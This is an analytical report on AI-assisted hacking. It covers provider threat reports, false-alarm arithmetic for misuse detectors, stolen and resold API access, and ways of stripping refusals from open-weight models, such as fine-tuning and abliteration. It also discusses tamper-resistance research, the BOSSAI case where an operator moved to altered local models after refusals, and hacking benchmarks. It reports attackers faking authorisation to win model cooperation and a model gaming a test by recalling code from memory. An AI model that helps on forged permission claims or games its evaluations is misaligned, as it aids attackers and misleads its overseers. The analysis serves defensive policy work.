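The hacking cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report suggest that detection often comes after the first successful break-ins. A Russian espionage group took email from at least eight organisations. A French-speaking activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets connected with European politics. People linked to the extortion gang ShinyHunters broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another of the gang's intrusions, the attackers went from one stolen access token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so an investigation that waits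 for a person to read the logs is unlikely to stop such an attack in time.

Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models, and says that their safeguards greatly reduce what they will do for an attacker. The finding is limited evidence, because Anthropic's report could not include misuse that the company failed to detect. But one case suggests that the safeguards made a difference. According to Anthropic, staff at the Chinese developer Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities into their own model, then gave up and switched to an older Claude model and a rival American company's model because they thought the safeguards there were weaker.

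None of the hacking case studies in Anthropic's report describes the July attack on Taiwan. Anthropic published only some of its cases, so this does not rule out that the attackers used Claude.

OpenAI's reports from June and October 2026 are about propaganda, not hacking. The June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, describes users who hid their location because OpenAI does not allow access from China. They then asked ChatGPT to edit work reports that set out their aims and their methods for avoiding detection on social media. Operators who are careful about their network address can still reveal a lot in what they type. The October report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, describes Russian and Iranian campaigns that used fake journalists and a think tank.

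Google also gets evidence from its subsidiary Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for the victims. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines that work with Google's observations of how its own model, Gemini, is misused, and describes attackers applying AI on an "industrial scale". Google reports the first case in which it believes an attacker used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks it may have found the flaw in time to prevent that. Google relies on classifiers, protections built into the model and account bans to counter misuse of Gemini.

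### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, and 100 of them belong to attackers. Its detector flags 99 per cent of the attackers' accounts and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other accounts. These numbers are invented, and that accuracy would be impressive for a real detector.

The detector flags 99 of the 100 attackers. It also flags 0.1 per cent of the other 9,999,900 accounts, which is about 10,000 innocent customers. Of roughly 10,100 alarms, 99 are right:

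99 ÷ (99 + 10,000) ≈ 0.98%

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct, even though the detector is rarely wrong about any particular account, because attackers are so rare. An alarm raises the chance that an account belongs to an attacker from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100. That is a thousandfold increase, but still a poor basis for a ban.

The provider could have people check every alarm. At half an hour each, this would take about 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person. It could instead run a second test on the flagged accounts. If that test kept 90 per cent of the attackers and only 1 per cent of the innocent customers, about 89 attackers and 100 innocent customers would remain, and almost half the remaining alarms would be correct. This works only if the second test makes different mistakes from the first. Two classifiers that both react to the word "exploit"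 will flag the same security students. The provider could also raise the threshold for an alarm, but would then miss more attackers.

This is one reason to combine evidence from text, account links and request patterns, as providers do. It is also a reason to respond mildly to uncertain alarms, because wrongly banning an account could shut down a company's product, whereas a customer would only be annoyed by one wrongly blocked request.

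GTG-1002 shows how hard it can be to distinguish the worst attackers from the rest. Guru and colleagues compared it with other users among 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, although several low-risk users had used more than its 30 recognised hacking techniques. It stood out because its framework chained the techniques together with little human help. Anthropic has since begun developing ways to detect that kind of chaining. The study includes only accounts that Anthropic caught, so it can't be used to estimate how many attackers Anthropic missed.

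### Telling an attack from a security test

Security testers are likely to make up a large and disproportionate share of the innocent customers whom a hacking detector flags. Their job is to break into systems with the owner's permission and report the weaknesses they find. They scan networks, test passwords and write programs that exploit flaws, just as attackers do. Only the owner's permission distinguishes their work from an attack, and a provider can't verify that permission from the contents of a request.

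Attackers take advantage of this by claiming to be doing authorised tests, as GTG-1002, SHADOW-AETHER-040 and the Taiwan operators all did. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* describes hackers who posed as students in "capture the flag" contests, where players practise breaking into systems built for the purpose. A provider that believes such stories helps some attackers, but rejecting them all would turn away the people who fix security flaws.

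Safeguards against hacking can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face investigated its 2026 break-in, the safeguards on the first hosted models it tried blocked its forensic work, according to the company's statement in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). An investigator has to examine the attacker's tools and commands, and a classifier can flag that work as an attack.

Some providers run verified-access programmes, in which security professionals show who they are and what they do, and can then use the model for work it would otherwise refuse. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program covers higher-risk activities that both attackers and defenders carry out. Anthropic's real-time safeguards block activities that have little defensive purpose, such as developing ransomware.

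Verification would also reduce false alarms. If 8,000 of the 10,000 innocent accounts flagged in the example belonged to verified professionals, the provider could set those alarms aside. Of the roughly 2,100 alarms left, 99 would be correct. That is nearly 5 per cent, about five times the original rate. This assumes that no attacker gets verified.

That assumption is doubtful, because a qualified security professional can also be an attacker. Anthropic's September report describes a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organisations. Two of its members were computing students, one of whom had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. That student might well pass a check of qualifications. Another attacker, who had broken into and extorted two companies, claimed to have earned legitimate rewards from both for reporting flaws.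 Verifying people's identities makes it easier to hold them responsible, but doesn't show what they will do next.

Attackers also have reason to steal verified accounts. Anthropic describes criminals who tried to reach restricted models through AI suppliers, testing companies and trusted-access programmes. One Russian-speaking group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen approaches, and all failed. A programme that gives trusted users greater abilities therefore needs to keep monitoring their accounts, at least for sudden changes in use.

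### Stolen and resold access

An account's details are useful only if they belong to the person making the requests. Many attackers use stolen API keys, the secret codes a provider uses to identify which customer to bill. The attacker gets free computing power, and the provider's records point to the victim. The French-speaking activist in Anthropic's report ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that the requests mixed with the owners' normal traffic. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

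Resellers create a similar problem. Some buy or steal access to a closed model and sell it on, often to customers in countries where the developer does not offer its service. The developer sees the reseller's accounts, which may use false names and stolen payment cards, and many unrelated people may share each account. Banning an account cuts off everyone using it, but the reseller can open another.

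Resale hides who is using a model, but the provider can still see the requests. A classifier can recognise an attack in the text, and the provider can block it. It is harder to link the request to the attacker's other activity and to identify a person whom the authorities could pursue. Anthropic can require users to prove their identity when it suspects resale, and it bans accounts that fail. That should help with accounts opened under false names, but less with stolen keys, because a key's real owner may be able to pass the check.

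People who buy access through intermediaries may not know which model they are using. Anthropic's report describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that advertised cheap access to Claude, but sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic passwords. Anthropic also says that two established Chinese developers secretly switched models. It says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as those of its own Kimi model, and that DeepSeek did something similar to users of certain programming agents in July 2026. Both companies allegedly kept Claude's answers as training material. Anthropic competes with these companies, and its allegations support its case for tighter controls on them. If the allegations are correct, an address for DeepSeek's API in an attacker's settings would show where the requests went,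 but might not show which model answered them. Nothing published suggests that models were switched in the Taiwan case.

### Attackers who use several companies' models

A provider can examine only the traffic that passes through its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the people OpenAI banned were increasingly using more than one company's models, and *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that they may use different models at different points in an operation. Each company then sees only part of a pattern that would be much easier to recognize in full.

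Companies can reduce the problem by sharing what they find. Anthropic says it gave its findings on a network of fake dating apps to other AI companies whose models the network had used along with Claude. But sharing usually begins after one company has recognised a case, so it helps less when the activity looks ordinary to every company.

According to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026), Hunt.io discovered a campaign in June 2026 in which Chinese attackers used both Claude Code and a DeepSeek model against government bodies and financial companies. Their targets included a chemical manufacturer and a telecoms company in Taiwan. Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong containing the attackers' logs, programs written to exploit flaws, and source code taken from the victims. The researchers could see how the attackers used the two models together, which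 neither Anthropic nor DeepSeek could have seen from its own records.

### Does it matter that Chinese developers stay silent?

Lee, who works on technology and geopolitics in Asia at the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that attacks using Chinese models are harder to trace and stop than attacks using Anthropic's or OpenAI's because Chinese developers do not disclose criminal uses of their models. Victims and other defenders therefore lack a source of warning that they have with some American models.

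In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic warned organisations about intrusions that they might not have discovered themselves, while the investigation was still under way. Lee contrasts this visibility with a case that the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 described in August 2026, in which hacking groups linked to the Chinese state had turned to DeepSeek and other open models. That account came from TeamT5, which had been watching the attackers, rather than from DeepSeek.

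Chinese companies and officials do discuss AI and hacking, but the two statements that come closest to contradicting Lee are about what models could do, and neither would alert a victim to an attack. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai warned the public about the hacking ability of its GLM-5.3 model and delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to work on safety. Martin's *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in September China's intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to Chinese infrastructure, but did not say that anyone had used them against China.

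Chinese developers seem able to see their customers' requests, so an inability to see them is unlikely to explain their silence. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek checked incoming requests for signs of particular programming agents and forwarded requests from some of those users. Xiaomi saved complete conversations, many of them from OpenClaw and another agent program, and replayed them through Claude. A company that can do this could probably also search for hacking. It might be privately reporting what it finds to the Chinese authorities, or it might have good reasons not to expose an operation that its own government supports, but outsiders cannot tell.

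Lee's argument is weaker as a comparison between the two countries, because American companies' reports are selective and often late. Anthropic published its account of GTG-1002 about two months after detecting the group, and its September 2026 report includes cases going back to the previous December. Private warnings can arrive much sooner, but only when the provider notices the attack. Outside researchers can also uncover an operation without a developer's report, as Trend Micro and Hunt.io did.

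The argument also applies only when the attacker uses the developer's own service. An American company hosting a DeepSeek model could report an attack regardless of what DeepSeek does. If the attacker self-hosts the model, DeepSeek would see no activity to report.

This last possibility may matter a good deal for Chinese state operations. OpenAI says that China's strategy for "cyber special operations" emphasises Chinese open-weight models that the operators run locally. OpenAI uses the term for covert work such as harassing dissidents and campaigning against foreign politicians, so this is only indirect evidence about hackers. But if any group works this way, the model's Chinese developer has no requests to examine, even if it publishes every case of misuse it finds.

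## What happens to safeguards after model weights are published

When a developer publishes a model's weights, only some of its safeguards go with them. Training a model to refuse requests changes its weights, so anyone who downloads them gets the refusals too. They also get any gaps in knowledge the developer created by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Classifiers, logs and account bans are part of the developer's service, so they don't come with the download. A hosting company can build its own, but an attacker who self-hosts the model has no reason to.

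Some developers also publish a filter, usually a small second model that screens requests and answers. The filter is a separate program, so anyone running the main model can leave it off. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists disabling such filters among the things a malicious user can do in secret, along with training away refusals and adding harmful abilities.

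Publishing a model's weights also makes mistakes harder to correct. If people find a wording that gets past a closed model's refusals, the developer can change the model or its classifiers, and every customer gets the change at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish an improved version, but the old copies keep working and nobody has to replace them. The International AI Safety Report, quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), says there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback" once the weights are available for download.

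Developers therefore have to find weaknesses before release by trying what an attacker would later do to the weights. Few seem to have done so. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, with reported pre-release tests of attacks that use further training. Engineers have also proposed encrypting weights so that a model runs only after someone authorises it. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), nobody has demonstrated this on any of the largest models. A model that required authorisation to run would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense.

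### How cheaply people remove refusals

A model learns to refuse late in its training, after it has acquired most of its knowledge. Refusal training mainly changes when the model uses that knowledge and doesn't remove it. Someone with the weights can remove the refusals by training the model further or by editing the weights directly (known as abliteration). Abliteration works because refusal in many chat models depends heavily on one pattern in the model's internal activity.

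Further training can undermine a model's refusals at almost no cost. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which ten examples and less than $0.20 in fees were enough to do this to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI's customers could train further through its API. The same attack worked on Meta's open-weight Llama 2, and the paper concludes that restricting open weights would miss the underlying problem. That is a fair point about the training technique, but a closed model's provider can inspect the training examples, monitor the altered model and withdraw it. Attackers can sometimes disguise the examples to pass inspection, but the provider still controls the service.

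According to the law firm Akerman, a Financial Times journalist removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in a test that took under ten minutes and no specialist hardware. The altered model then produced working malware and other material that the original had refused to provide. The creator of the tool the journalist used says that people have made more than 3,500 altered models with it, and that these models have been downloaded 13 million times.

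An attacker can therefore download a model whose safeguards have already been removed. The download figure is a poor measure of how many attackers do this, since one person can download many models and some users just dislike having harmless questions refused. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that such models have recently become more accessible and popular. According to CTC Sentinel (2026), Tech Against Terrorism found almost no guardrails left on the altered models when it piloted a test of AI models for terrorist misuse.

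*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest measurements. It tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion weights. For each model and method, the study tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10 per cent of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. It rated the altered model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly they complied. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering. The limit on lost ability makes this result more worrying, because a search without one can select a model that complies with every request but has lost most of its ability.

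Newer models are not reliably harder to alter. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer releases from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families. Young applied several editing methods to each model with the same search budget, then used an automatic judge to count how many of 972 harmful requests the model still refused. After the established kind of editing, the newer release's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point lower than the older one's to 37 points higher. After a more recent kind, it ranged from 26 points lower to 34 points higher. Only one increase, for OLMo under the established methods, clearly exceeded the variation between repeated runs.

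When Young applied the established methods, the newer Gemma model kept more of its refusals overall than its predecessor, but only because it kept more of those for malicious code requests. It kept fewer of its refusals for other requests. Refusals on different subjects may therefore differ in strength, and a developer could perhaps strengthen those that concern hacking. However, Young gave each method a limited number of attempts, and a patient attacker could make more.

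An attacker who removes the refusals from an open-weight model gets roughly the hacking ability it already had, and sometimes less. Young cites an experiment in which editing raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, but its score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50.

### Training models to resist tampering

Some researchers try to make refusals survive tampering by simulating it during training. They alter the model as an attacker would, train it to refuse anyway, and repeat this many times. Young describes a version that cut the success rate of one editing attack on Llama 3 8B from 53 to 10 per cent.

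Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models, including five variants of that Llama model that other researchers had hardened, one of them by simulating the removal of refusals. All five failed against at least one method. This does not contradict the 10 per cent figure, which came from a test against a single attack. The designers of a defence have to choose which attacks to simulate, and an attacker can use a different one. In another example from Young, edits to the weights succeeded 79 to 98 per cent of the time against defences designed to withstand further training, compared with 99 per cent on the undefended model.

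Designers also tend to report better results than outsiders can reproduce. They usually measure resistance in training steps, which are small adjustments to the weights, each made after the model processes a batch of examples. Hossain and colleagues cite a review in which designers often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but the best defences lasted only several hundred when other researchers attacked them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also gives a figure of several hundred steps for methods that try to make a model unlearn dangerous material. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites evidence that unlearning can hide knowledge without removing it. In some cases, further training on as few as ten unrelated examples broke the best methods.

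If tampering took a week instead of ten minutes, some people would not do it themselves. But only one person has to succeed, because they can then publish the altered weights for everyone else. A defence that slows tampering would therefore need to stop nearly everyone with the skill and the motive, including hobbyists who enjoy the challenge.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested whether removing dangerous biology from the training data could stop people from using an open-weight model to get help with biological weapons. The model couldn't reveal what it had never learned. They searched the training documents for terms that often appear in texts on dangerous biology. In their strictest version, they deleted every document with two or more such terms,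 about 8 per cent of the main collection. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents during the last stage of training and restored those it judged harmless. The classifier increased the computing required by less than 1 per cent.

They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word). The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on tests of the dangerous topics. The researchers then attacked the filtered models by training them further on the kind of text the filter had removed. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best safeguards added after training.

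This is the strongest result of its kind described here, but the attack used only about 0.05 per cent as much text as the original training, and a well-funded attacker could train on far more. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool. Combining filtering with a method that disrupts the model's handling of harmful material helped against this, but none of the defences tested withstood an attack that combined supplied information with further training.

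Filtering also depends on finding the documents to remove. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, note that labelling text is expensive, and that larger models learn more from each example, so a few mislabelled documents might be enough to restore an ability. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Rathi and Radford in which filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models. Their largest model had 1.8 billion weights, so the trend may not continue in the larger models that attackers would want.

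Shilov and colleagues propose concentrating dangerous knowledge in one part of the model during training, then deleting that part before release. They tested this by removing one of two languages from one model and biology from another. In these tests, the method was less affected by labelling errors than filtering was. A developer could keep the complete model for trusted customers and publish the reduced one.

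### Would these methods work for hacking?

Filtering suits biology because most people who use a language model never need to know how a virus becomes more infectious. Hacking, however, draws on skills that programmers use every day, such as reading unfamiliar code, finding the cause of a crash and writing a script to test it. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of how models handle security requests, divides each of 430 tasks into three stages. The model first explains a flaw, then shows that it is real, for example by making the program crash, and finally writes an exploit that an attacker could use. A defender needs the first two stages to fix the flaw. A filter that removed only texts about the third stage would leave the model with most of the skills needed to write an exploit.

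*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes an attempt to mark hazardous passages in training text so that the model would treat them differently. Ordinary encyclopaedia text was enough to preserve the model's other knowledge when the hazardous passages were about biology. For security, the researchers had to add 4,173 documents from the same field, because harmless security knowledge is so similar to the hazardous kind that the model tended to refuse legitimate questions.

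Anyone who wanted to put the missing knowledge back could easily find it. *RedSage* (2026) describes a language model for security professionals and a curated collection of public manuals, tutorials, accounts of penetration tests and descriptions of hacking techniques. Together with an additional set of security documents, the collection comes to about 850 million tokens, nearly three times as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models. The comparison is rough, because the subjects and models differ. A developer who prevented people from teaching a model about hacking would also prevent work like RedSage, which is meant to help defenders.

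Agents may not need to have learned the facts during training. The framework behind the July attack searched vulnerability databases and published security research while it worked. In the biology experiment, supplying information this way got past the filtering. An agent would still need enough general skill to apply what it read, but a developer could hardly remove that skill without ruining the model for programmers.

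Rathi and Radford, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), accept that it is hard to filter information with both good and bad uses, but still consider filtering safer than relying on later training. Filtering might work for narrow subjects that few programmers need, such as the control systems of one type of power plant. It is unlikely to remove the general skills needed to break into an office portal with a predictable password.

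Even perfect tamper resistance would preserve any mistakes in how the developer trained the model to refuse requests. If the model accepted false claims of permission to test a system, an attacker could simply make such a claim, without tampering with the weights.

### BOSSAI: one operator and 12 agents

One attacker's files record what happened when several models refused to help. *BOSSAI*, published by the security company Acronis on 4 November 2026, describes a single operator in Taiwan who used 12 AI agents against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. The targets included emergency services, banks, universities, military systems, online shops and gambling sites. Nine of the agents were active during the 12 days that Acronis examined. Unlike the agents in the July attack, they could not pass work to each other, so the operator copied and pasted one agent's output into the next.

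Acronis found all this on the operator's own server. According to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026), the server held more than 90,000 files, including the agents' conversations, the operator's command history, hacking tools and victims' data. From these files, the researchers could see what kinds of models the operator had used, which Dream could not determine for the July attack.

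The agents collected data or gained access at about ten organisations in Taiwan, Mexico and Thailand. In Taipei they took emergency dispatch records covering seven districts, with times, types of incident and street-level locations. They also found a fire department platform where anyone could view patient records from 2018, including heart traces and ambulance video, without logging in. Acronis lists medical data among the stolen material in its summary, but The Hacker News notes that the detailed account of this platform describes the records only as exposed. In Thailand the agents took data from three universities after the operator listed 489 possible targets at 45 institutions. *Taiwan operator used 12 AI agents in cyber attacks* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that in Mexico the operator compiled about 206,800 phone records with names and addresses.

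Commercial models helped the operator build and maintain the infrastructure, but they repeatedly refused to look for or exploit weaknesses in other people's systems. Several asked for proof that the work was legal and declined when the operator provided none. Chinese open models refused too, and some lectured the operator on cyber law. The operator then moved the attacking agents almost entirely to altered models running on local machines.

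Acronis describes those models as less effective and short of computing power. The models reported weaknesses that did not exist, treated failed tests as successes and missed targets. The agents also produced more material than one person could check. Some of the problems had other causes. A scanning tool falsely reported a critical flaw at Taiwan's national disaster-response centre. The operator had told the agents not to ask anyone questions, and one of them dropped a Honduran military system because it judged the system outside its assignment.

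### How much did the refusals achieve?

The refusals slowed the operator down and led them to use weaker tools. The Chinese models' refusals suggest that safety training can hinder an attacker even after the developer has published the weights. However, Acronis' summary does not make clear whether the operator ran those models locally or through a provider, whose filters could have contributed to the refusals.

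It is harder to say how much less effective the attack became. Acronis did not compare the same model before and after alteration, and the local models may have performed badly mainly because they had to be small enough to run on the operator's hardware. Removing refusals could also have added to the false findings. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) found that altered Gemma and Qwen models used fewer hedging words and, given identical evidence, made optimistic bets 7 to 12 percentage points more often than the originals. However, those bets concerned financial markets, and the altered Gemma model became less confident while the altered Qwen model became more confident. A better-equipped operator could run a larger altered model and might lose much less performance.

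The operator's requests were also unusually easy to refuse. Acronis says it is unclear what the models would have done if the operator had forged a letter of permission. False claims of authorisation did get models to cooperate in the July attack and in the two Claude operations described earlier. BOSSAI therefore shows that refusals can hinder an attacker who asks openly, but it is weaker evidence about one who lies well. It is also a single case, known because the operator left a server exposed, and more careful attackers may do better with altered models.

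Even with weaker models, the operator reached about ten organisations. Some of the security weaknesses were so basic that exploiting them took little skill. The refusals slowed the attack, but the operator could keep trying.

The providers of the commercial models received the requests that their models refused and the requests for help with infrastructure. But once the attacking agents ran on local models, no provider could examine their requests or cut off their access.

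Taiwanese investigators came to the case through an arrest in Taoyuan. *駭入消防救護系統、截聽派遣無線電搶喪葬生意 中壢警溯源再逮4人2人羈押* (報新聞, 2026) reports that on 2 September police there arrested a man who had allegedly told bereaved families that a public agency had sent him to arrange their funerals. Police spent more than two months working out how he learned of the deaths, partly from records of abnormal connections to emergency systems. *駭客入侵消防救護系統！賣OHCA資訊協助殯葬業搶大體 桃園消防局：已調整安全機制* (張, 2026) reports that Taiwan's Investigation Bureau suspects three hackers of using BOSSAI since April to collect details of cardiac arrests and other emergencies, and of selling those details to funeral businesses.

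This differs from Acronis' account of a lone operator with no clear aim beyond making money. One person may have run the server while the others had different roles, but that is a guess. A court ordered two of the three held in custody, and prosecutors released the third on bail. Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026) cautions that neither Acronis nor the authorities have shown that all three took part in every attack on the server, and nobody has been convicted.

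## How well open-weight models can hack, and who has used them

In autumn 2026 the best open-weight models could hack about as well as the best closed models had four to seven months earlier. That range comes from tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST; the UK AI Security Institute (AISI); and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The tests measure what an attacker could do with a model that nobody can withdraw. The record of real attacks is less complete, because investigators can often identify the framework an attacker used but not the model.

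If the Taiwan operator used an open-weight model, it was probably no better at hacking than GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released on 16 June. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking at its release. Two stronger ones, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, came out after the attack had ended.

### What the testers ask a model to do

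ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. For each one, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. It then builds the most powerful exploit it can and earns credit for each milestone, from crashing V8 to making it run any code the attacker chooses. CAISI also uses CTF-Archive, a set of 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges.

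AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks from AISI's collection. The easiest tasks suit a data analyst with little security training, and the hardest usually require a specialist with ten or more years' experience.

Short tasks do not show whether a model can carry out a whole operation, so AISI also builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. In one range, "The Last Ones", a model starts with a foothold in a small company's network of about 20 machines and has to complete a chain of 32 steps to take over the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The network has no defenders, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms.

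### Scores beside the best closed models

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the two agencies' joint results for Moonshot's model. Anthropic and the security company Irregular published tests of GLM-5.3 in the autumn. Anthropic's results are in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Irregular's are in a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), which also gives Anthropic's main figures.

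| Test | Open-weight models | Closed models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench, share of milestones reached (CAISI, July) | GLM-5.2: 21.4% | Mythos Preview: 57.2%; GPT-5.5: 40.7%; Opus 4.8: 38.1% |
| CTF-Archive, challenges solved (CAISI, July) | GLM-5.2: 39.3% | GPT-5.5: 70.5%; Mythos Preview: 65.6%; Opus 4.8: 48.4% |
| ExploitBench, flaws that gave full control (UK AISI and CAISI, August) | Kimi K3: 0 of 41 | Most capable models: 20 of 41 on average |
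| The Last Ones, average step reached out of 32 (UK AISI and CAISI, August) | Kimi K3: 17; GLM-5.2: 11 | Most capable US models: 28.5 |
| Working exploits, share of attempts (Anthropic, September) | GLM-5.3: 12% | Mythos: 14% |
| Multi-stage attacks completed at least once (Irregular, October) | GLM-5.3: 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a test that was not identical |

CAISI tested the closed models with their providers' classifiers and similar safeguards switched off, so its figures measure what those models can do and overstate what an ordinary customer could get from them. The open-weight scores do not overstate what users could get in this way. The agencies' figures also vary slightly. The Kimi K3 assessment gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24 per cent on ExploitBench, while CAISI's earlier report gives it 21.4 per cent. Both scores are well below Kimi K3's 32 per cent and further still below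 those of the closed models.

Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable of developing exploits as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Anthropic's result puts GLM-5.3 close to Mythos, whose preview version Anthropic withheld from general release in April because of its hacking ability. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in showing that open-weight ones are dangerous, but CAISI separately called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking released so far.

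The gap looks wider on longer operations. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* concludes that the best closed models lead more in reliability and efficiency over long operations than in basic security knowledge. A model that writes a good exploit may still lose track of which machines it controls or repeat a failed approach. AISI is more cautious about interpreting results from its own range, where GLM-5.2 kept pace with a stronger closed model as far as step 11 and then stalled. The record of a stalled run does not show whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or could not sustain its plan.

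### Turning scores into months

Testers measure an open-weight model's lag in months by finding the first closed model to reach its score and comparing release dates. CAISI and AISI both found that GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, so it was about four months behind. AISI's finding was for its short tasks. On the range "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a lag of nearly seven months. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse on the range. For models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

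NIST estimates that GLM-5.3 is around four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it six to seven months behind on an index that Epoch AI compiles from hacking tests.

The spacing of releases could explain much of this difference, because a slightly lower score can add two months to the estimated lag. Two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made a large jump in April 2026, and GLM-5.3 came out in August. A tester who finds GLM-5.3 level with the April models gets a lag of about four months. A tester who finds it slightly below them has to match it with a model from February or earlier, which makes the lag six months or more.

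The testers also disagree about whether open-weight models are closer to the frontier in hacking than in other work. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind in hacking but about six months behind overall, where it matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind overall between January and May 2026, less than Barry's later figure for hacking. The testers used different tests, models and periods, so neither pattern is well established.

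An open-weight model that is only a few months behind can still be much less capable when closed models are improving quickly. CAISI combines its test results into a score, and each extra 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points below it would solve the task about one time in 11. Kimi K3 was only a few months behind, but it never gained full control of V8, while the best closed models did so for about half the flaws.

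Closed models have since improved. In April, only one model had completed "The Last Ones". AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. With their hacking safeguards disabled, the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, they could solve a range like Zero Energy in the first half of 2027, although AISI says it does not know whether the gap will change.

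### How far to trust the scores

Some test results reflect memory more than skill. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model relied partly on code it had reconstructed from memory. A model that remembers the original code can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions, but this wouldn't help it find a real flaw that was already in the original. Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models, so the problem inflates scores for both open and closed models and may not change the gap between them much.

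The tests may also understate what open-weight models can do in an attacker's hands, because AISI did not tune its set-up to get the most out of each model. The Taiwan operator had built software to rank routes, recheck findings and divide the work between agents. The same model could have done better with that software than it did in AISI's range, though nobody has tested this.

Hardware limits who can use this ability in private. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on rented data-centre chips, the kind that companies use to serve models to many customers. The BOSSAI operator's local models were short of computing power. Most attackers would have to rent powerful servers to match the performance in these tests, or buy access from a hosting company, which would receive their requests.

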